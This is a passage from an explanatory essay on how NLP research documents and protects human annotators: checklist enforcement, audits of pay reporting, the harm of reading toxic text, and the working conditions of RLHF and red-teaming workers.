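Authors may answer no if they give a reason or supply the missing information, and ACL Rolling Review (ARR) does not treat a no as grounds for rejection. Authors who systematically leave out reasons or section numbers risk desk rejection, meaning rejection without a full review. Since December 2024, ARR has also warned that it may desk-reject papers with misleading answers, such as a yes to every question regardless of relevance. Under the written rules, authors therefore risk more by hiding low pay than by admitting it.

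Full ethics reviews are rare, at about 4% of submissions according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*. Using annotators does not by itself justify one, though signs of exploitation or potentially traumatising material may. If the only problem is a poor account of consent, the ordinary reviewer is supposed to raise it. The ACL also says on its *reviewers* page that it is "sorely lacking" the volunteers to do all the ethics reviewing it would like.

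The published EMNLP checklists suggest that enforcement is loose. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 accepted papers. Authors answered yes least often in the section on annotators, but many NLP papers use no annotators, so this is little evidence about disclosure. The explanations for "no" answers are better evidence. In the main track, 2,074 "no" answers required an explanation. Authors left 213 of these explanations blank and wrote ten words or fewer for another 721. The blanks are the stronger evidence of loose enforcement, since ten words can be enough.

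In 77 of the 1,809 main-track papers (4.3%), authors contradicted themselves about annotators, usually by saying they had used none and then answering yes to a question about them. All 77 papers were accepted.

Authors have some incentive to tick yes. Jinnath and Zhao cite Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), who found that papers with more yes answers on an earlier reproducibility checklist had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers report more, but an author who sees the pattern will still be less willing to answer no.

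### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined the papers themselves rather than what authors said in checklists. They searched titles and abstracts from six ACL venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and found 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. They defined a task as one set of instructions applied to one set of data, so labelling the same tweets for sentiment and then for political stance would count as two tasks. Their results are not comparable with Shmueli and colleagues' finding that 17% of papers discussed pay, because that study counted crowdsourcing papers from 2015 to 2020.

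A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. To test it, the researchers hand-coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers. At least two people coded each paper and then settled their disagreements. The model matched the final answers 79.9% of the time, and the coders had matched each other 79.2% of the time before discussion. The model agreed with the hand coding on 90.6% of tasks for the payment rate and 81.2% for whether annotators were paid, but only 59.4% for how they were recruited. The figures on pay are therefore more reliable than those on crowdsourcing.

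Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

reporting score = applicable attributes reported ÷ all applicable attributes

Ten attributes apply to every task, including recruitment, training, the number of annotators and compensation, while others depend on the task. If a team hires one linguist to mark parts of speech in 500 sentences, only the basic ten apply, because there are no crowdworkers to screen and no other annotators with whom to measure agreement. If the paper reports the linguist's recruitment, expertise and education, the number of annotators and the number of sentences, it scores 5/10, or 0.5. Reporting pay as well would raise the score to 0.6. If the linguist had labelled hate speech instead, five more attributes would apply, including age and political orientation, and the same five details would score 5/15, or 0.33.

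The score does not depend on how much annotators earned. A paper gets the same credit for reporting $2 an hour, reporting $20 an hour, saying "annotators were paid", or stating that they worked for nothing.

The separate categories show what changed after the checklist arrived:

| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation not reported | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Annotators paid | 28.5% | 48.0% |
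| Annotators unpaid | 9.0% | 15.3% |
| Specific payment figure given | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Guidelines available | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotator training reported | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Country of residence reported | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Annotators recruited by crowdsourcing | 46.7% | 25.0% |

Reporting clearly improved, though the gains on pay are smaller than they first look. About a quarter of the fall in unreported compensation came from tasks where annotators were unpaid, which include authors labelling their own data. Authors have become much more likely to mention that they paid annotators, but the share of those tasks with a specific pay figure hardly moved, from 64% to 66%.

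Even a specific figure may not be an hourly wage, since the category includes prices per task and totals for a whole job. Comparing an hourly wage with the local minimum wage also requires knowing where the annotators lived, which authors reported for only about one task in seven.

The fall in crowdsourcing also complicates the comparison. The share of tasks done by students, experts, hired assistants and other specified groups outside the crowd platforms rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. A paper counts as reporting paid work if it describes its annotators as full-time employees, so some of the improvement may come from a change in who does the annotation. The before-and-after figures don't separate crowdworkers from other annotators, so they don't measure how much the reporting of crowdworkers' pay has improved.

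Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that their keyword search may favour papers that describe annotation well. They compared their sample with a random sample of 3,000 papers, 1,085 of which contained usable annotation tasks. The significant differences between the two averaged 5.2 percentage points, in no consistent direction. These differences are small compared with the change in unreported compensation, but they mean the exact percentages may not hold for ACL papers as a whole.

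### Did the checklist cause the improvement?

Reporting was already improving before 2022, so comparing two four-year periods cannot show what the checklist added. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series. They estimated the trend in the average score from 2018 to 2021 and extended it past 2022 as a guess at what would have happened without the checklist. They then looked for a jump in 2022 and a change in slope afterwards.

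The score rose modestly in 2022, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. It then kept rising, but more slowly than before. Of the three conferences they examined separately, EMNLP scored fairly high throughout, while ACL and especially NAACL started much lower and caught up. All three levelled off at similar scores after 2022, so the researchers suggested that the checklist may have made reporting more uniform.

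They offer two main explanations for the missing jump. The average may hide opposite trends in different kinds of study, or the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because NeurIPS had introduced its own checklist in 2021. The ACL's history supports the second explanation. EMNLP had ethics reviewers in 2020, and by 2021 both NAACL and ACL were asking authors how they had determined fair pay. Researchers were therefore already under some pressure to report before 2022, and those first rules may have caused some of the earlier rise.

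Improvement may also have slowed because researchers increasingly use annotators to judge the output of language models. They describe this work less fully than the creation of datasets, more often leaving out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that some authors rate the outputs themselves without saying so. The early rules may not have helped, since the 2021 FAQ mentioned annotators' pay only in connection with new datasets, although the gap has persisted under a checklist that covers all annotators. But scores for both kinds of task levelled off at about the same time, so the growth of model evaluation cannot fully explain the slowdown.

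None of this shows that the checklist failed or slowed progress. Four years is a short period for projecting a trend, and a score capped at 1 cannot keep rising in a straight line. The starting date is also approximate, because conferences adopted ARR and the checklist on different schedules. Most importantly, the study has no comparison group of similar venues without a checklist, so we cannot tell whether reporting would otherwise have kept improving, levelled off sooner or declined.

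The audit also does not show whether annotators are better paid. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that silence about a practice does not prove its absence, so some authors who never mentioned pay may have paid well. Authors can also disclose a poor wage. Finding out whether pay has improved would require converting the reported amounts into hourly wages and comparing them with the minimum wage where the annotators lived. The 744 tasks with a specific payment figure would be a good starting point.

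## Who protects the people who rate harmful text and train aligned models?

ACL venues ask authors to report any warnings they gave annotators about disturbing text, but not how the text affected the annotators. Few researchers have studied these effects.

### What is known about harm

Most of the evidence concerns content moderators, who decide which posts a social media platform should remove. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites studies linking that work to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

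Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, concluded that prolonged exposure to hate speech harms annotators mentally and physically. But their paper is a literature review that relies heavily on research about moderators. They had also planned to survey annotators about their welfare, but didn't have time to get IRB approval.

How well the findings on moderators apply to annotators depends on the job. Someone who labels abuse full time for months is in much the same position as a moderator, unlike someone who spends twenty minutes on a Prolific task. But a Prolific worker may do several such tasks in a day for requesters who don't know about one another. Al Emadi and Zaghouani argue that annotation is harder than moderation because annotators have to read each post closely enough to choose between several labels. This is plausible, but they had no data to test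 it.

Direct reports of harm to annotators are brief. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) notes that toxic text affected its annotators' mental health, but does not measure the effect. In *Locating Risk*, the interview study of task designers, one designer recalled a worker saying that a task had given him PTSD. Reports like these are good evidence that annotation can hurt people, but they are of almost no use for estimating how often it does.

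### Harm that researchers seek and harm they stumble on

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) classifies harm by its type (such as hate speech or misinformation), by whether researchers went looking for it, and by whom it affects.

Annotators working on a hate-speech filter read far more abuse than annotators marking parts of speech in web pages, who may come across a hateful post by accident. But the hate-speech annotators can prepare for it, while the others may get no warning because nobody thought of their project as dangerous. Kirk and colleagues wrote their guidelines mainly for projects that seek out harmful text, although accidental exposure is harder to plan for.

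Harmful text can affect the people it describes, the people who work with it and the people who read the resulting paper. Protecting one group can hurt another. For example, deleting every post that contains the word "gay" would spare annotators some abuse, but it would also remove much of what gay people write about themselves.

Reactions to harmful text also vary. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which men and conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did, so a researcher's own reaction is a poor guide to what annotators can bear. One designer in *Locating Risk* nevertheless assumed that most crowdworkers had already seen this kind of material online.

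Kirk and colleagues compare harmful text to the hazardous materials in a chemistry laboratory, which nobody handles without a safety protocol. Their protocol has five steps: brief the team, check in regularly, limit exposure, offer support and hold a debriefing. They also provide HARMCHECK, a checklist on which authors describe how they protected annotators. They did not test any of these measures, and they acknowledge that, as researchers at well-resourced Western institutions, they could not claim to have centred annotators' views.

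### Do the protections work?

**Warnings and opt-outs.** Kirk and colleagues concede, citing psychological research, that content warnings can reinforce harm, but think the benefits for readers of papers probably outweigh the risk. A warning also lets annotators decide whether to take the job, even if it does nothing to reduce distress. Most of Huang and colleagues' workers wanted a warning, but they disagreed about whether it should be general or specific.

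*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) describes careful protections for annotators. The researchers warned them before they accepted the task, in an information sheet and in the consent form. Annotators could leave and still be paid for the work they had completed, and each round took under 30 minutes. By contrast, a designer in *Locating Risk* assured workers that quitting would not affect them negatively, but paid them nothing if they quit. Under that rule, workers who leave because of disturbing text lose pay for more work if the text appears later in the task.

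Some papers report very little about how annotators were protected. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of labelled song lyrics, states that annotators knew the nature of the material and that the team considered its sensitivity "when organizing the annotation process". This doesn't specify what the team did.

**Limits on exposure.** For *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, researchers limited annotators to 50 samples a day and held a daily 15-minute well-being session. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting exposure and sharing difficult material across the team. Masakhane's *Annotator Safety and Mental Health* recommends limiting exposure and rotating tasks. None of the three gives evidence for a particular limit.

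Sharing the work among more people is not obviously better, either. If distress builds up with repeated exposure, ten people reading 50 posts each will probably suffer less in total than one person reading 500. But if a single post can bring back a traumatic memory, involving ten people makes it more likely that someone will have that reaction. Researchers would need to know which kind of harm is more common to choose a sensible limit.

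Kirk and colleagues admit that the average laboratory can't afford its own counselling service, and suggest referring people to campus services or free resources. Crowdworkers don't have access to campus services. Cheaper measures have had mixed results in the studies that Park and colleagues review. Pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions among people annotating footage of car accidents, but cute and relaxing pictures had no effect on people moderating racist, sexist and threatening text.

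Regular contact with annotators may be a more practical way to protect them. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), researchers obtained separate ethics approvals because of the risk to annotators' mental health, then hired four part-time workers through a staffing agency. The workers signed consent forms and earned $15 an hour for roughly 20 hours a week over eight weeks. They also met the researchers for group discussions to refine definitions. Such meetings also give researchers a chance to notice that someone is struggling, which is hard with an anonymous crowdworker.

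**Softened text.** Blurring images or turning them grey has reduced moderators' distress in several studies without making their decisions less accurate. Text is harder to soften, because it is the meaning that hurts. Park and colleagues built a tool that covers up the group a comment attacks and rewrites offensive phrases in milder language. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site, divided into four groups:

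- one saw the original comments
- one saw comments with the target hidden
- one saw comments with milder wording
- one had both changes and could click to reveal the original

Participants who saw altered comments rated the hatred as less severe, and in interviews they described the tool as a buffer. But the researchers detected no difference between the groups in fatigue or negative emotion. With an average of 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a single simulated session can't show what happens after months of real work. Still, this is one of the few controlled tests of a protection for people who read hateful text. The participants' praise did not match their measured emotions, which is a reason to be careful with protections whose only evidence is that people liked them.

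### What requesters tell workers

The designers in *Locating Risk* came from industry (16) and academia (7), and most had used Prolific or MTurk. They disagreed about what counts as a warning. One listed keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups" with the task, while another thought an honest description of the task was enough. Others named the type of content or the feelings it might provoke, such as fear and depression.

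Several researchers worried that a specific warning would distort their data, because workers who expect bias will look for it. One used vague wording as a compromise, and another suggested delaying the warning until a worker's second or third task. Vague wording may be defensible when the content is mild and the study depends on spontaneous reactions. Delaying the warning is not defensible, because workers will already have read the material by then.

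Designers also had trouble learning whether they had hurt anyone. On one platform, workers who left early never saw the feedback form, so it missed the people most likely to be upset. One designer added a pop-up to ask for their feedback as they left. Another had stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerate their complaints.

Outside pressure had some effect. All seven academics said their IRBs had classed their research as exempt from the stricter rules, but the review process seemed to make them more mindful of risk. Some designers added warnings because a conference might otherwise reject the paper, though a warning written to satisfy a reviewer can be too general to help a worker. In industry, one company had a department that checked every task before launch, while a designer at another said nothing would happen to anyone who ignored the guidelines.

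### How people train an aligned model

Many of these tasks now help train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce the replies that people prefer. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reconstructs the process from documents that five companies published about six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini.

People first write examples of good replies, from which the model learns to follow instructions. They then compare several of the model's replies to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The standard formula turns two scores into a prediction of which reply a person would choose:

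probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Some also ask people to label unsafe replies or to provoke the model into producing them (red-teaming).

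Each step corresponds to a type of crowdwork that Shmueli and colleagues described, and the risks follow from the type:

| Step | What people do | Type of task | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Write prompts and good replies | Production | Revealing personal information |
| Ranking | Compare the model's replies | Evaluation | Revealing opinions; coming across harmful text unprepared |
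| Safety labels | Mark replies as violent, sexual or hateful | Labelling | Reading harmful text repeatedly |
| Red-teaming | Provoke harmful replies and judge them | Production and evaluation | Inventing harmful requests as well as reading the results |

Task design affects how much workers have to read. For OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, workers ranked four to nine replies at a time. Ranking nine replies yields up to 36 comparisons, while judging 36 separate pairs would mean reading 72 replies. The comparisons from a ranking overlap, so they carry less information than 36 independent ones, but ranking still yields more information per reply read.

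Existing protections fit red-teaming worst. The worker's job is to get a model to produce harmful text, so nobody can soften that text in advance, and workers who are good at the job will see more of it.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published an early example in 2022, which Chalkidis describes. They hired experienced US workers on MTurk, kept the most prolific, and later recruited others through the freelancing site Upwork. About 68% of the workers were white, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had been to university. Workers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to elicit harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so the project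 needed their opinions as well as their labour.

### What developers disclose

The early papers did fairly well on the ACL's questions about instructions, recruitment and demographics. OpenAI reported hiring 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, described their backgrounds and published its full guidelines. Anthropic published demographic figures and excerpts from its instructions.

Chalkidis found that disclosure then declined sharply. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models gave no further information about how it hired or prepared annotators. Meta described how it screened writers for Llama 2 but not how many annotators it used or who they were, and the documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contained nothing on hiring. His audit only covers models released up to August 2025.

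Some developers do make general statements about data workers. In its documentation for Claude 3, Anthropic said it used several data work platforms, which were responsible for "engaging and managing" the workers. It listed the workers' tasks as choosing between replies, evaluating them and testing the model for vulnerabilities. It included a similar statement for Claude 4 in May 2025. Google said that all data for the first Gemini models met its own best practices, which it based on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition.

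Google's statement deserves some credit for committing the company to a standard that critics can cite against it. But an ACL author has to report what workers earned and why that was adequate, and readers can't determine either from Google's statement. The statement also names the platforms as responsible for workers, which leaves unclear who would act if a platform treated them badly.

### A survey of data workers in Kenya

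*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. Of these, 89 (66%) said they saw graphic content at work, and 60 (45%) saw it every day. The most common salary was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earns $250 a month for 50 hours a week makes about $1.15 an hour. Workers who saw more graphic content did not earn more.

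Most respondents (79 of 134) said they had ever worked directly for a large technology company; 51 named OpenAI and 35 named Meta. About half of those 79 saw graphic content daily, compared with 20 of the other 55. The survey did not separate current jobs from past ones, so Wilson and colleagues rightly avoid blaming the companies for the difference.

The researchers recruited respondents through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective, which may attract people with grievances, so the percentages don't represent Kenyan data workers in general. The survey also measured exposure rather than harm. Half the respondents did content moderation, so much of the graphic content may have come from moderating social media. Only 33 checked user preferences, the task closest to RLHF. Respondents were unpaid because the researchers' institution did not allow payment.

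### Outside both kinds of review

A university team collecting the same data would probably face review by an IRB, a conference, or both. A company can lawfully avoid both. Most company projects fall outside the Common Rule. Some companies have their own accredited boards or hire outside ones, but those boards review research. *Locating Risk* explains that crowdwork a company doesn't plan to publish academically may get an internal compliance check or no review.

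The conference checklist applies only to submitted papers, so it does not cover a model that a developer announces in a report on its own website. If other researchers then use the model in an ACL paper, they have to report on the annotators they hired themselves, not on those who trained the model. The work with the most exposure to harmful text can therefore receive the least outside scrutiny. ACL venues could ask authors to cite what a developer has disclosed about its data workers, but they cannot make the developer disclose more.

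### Does feedback from AI spare people?

Developers increasingly use models instead of people to judge text. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model produces or evaluates replies according to a written list of principles, and developers train on the results. Chalkidis reports that most of the training data for recent Llama and Qwen models came from other models. This should reduce the total amount of harmful text that people read. But the job could get worse for the remaining workers if models handle the easy cases and people handle the difficult ones.

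Suppose a company has ten people each check 1,000 replies, 100 of which are disturbing. The company then has a model check 8,000 of the 10,000 replies, including 200 of the 1,000 disturbing ones, and keeps two people to check the rest. People read 800 disturbing replies in total instead of 1,000, but each remaining worker reads 400 instead of 100.

These numbers are invented, and developers have not published the real ones. *Locating Risk* lends the worry some support, citing earlier research suggesting that automating routine annotation leaves people with more complex and sensitive material. Content moderation offers a partial comparison. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 report from X in which people had handled 99.75% of the hate-speech posts the platform removed. That figure reflects the limits of automated moderation at the time more than how well today's models can judge replies. To settle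 the matter, developers would need to publish how many disturbing items each worker sees before and after a model takes over part of the job.

### Do better conditions produce better data?

Several designers in *Locating Risk* believed that honest requesters get a good reputation and attract careful workers. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. But these are impressions, and short answers can have other causes.

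*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026) is closer to alignment work. The researchers asked 30 Prolific workers to judge the fairness of short texts and explain how their own backgrounds had affected their judgements. Workers deliberated more slowly, gave detailed reasons and sometimes changed their minds. The questions also required emotional exposure. Collecting richer data may therefore demand more of workers, which is not always good for them.

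*HateBuffer* provides the best evidence that workers can be protected without making their labels much less accurate. Accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 in all four groups, and two of the groups that saw altered text caught slightly more hate speech. But participants also rated the altered comments as less severe, so softened text may be suitable for deciding whether to remove a comment but not for training a reward model to judge how bad a reply is.

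Opt-outs raise a similar problem. If the people most upset by a certain kind of abuse leave, the remaining annotators may judge it more leniently, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. Keeping upset people in the task is not acceptable, but requesters can pay those who leave for the work they have done, record how many left, and recruit replacements from the same groups, with the same freedom to leave.
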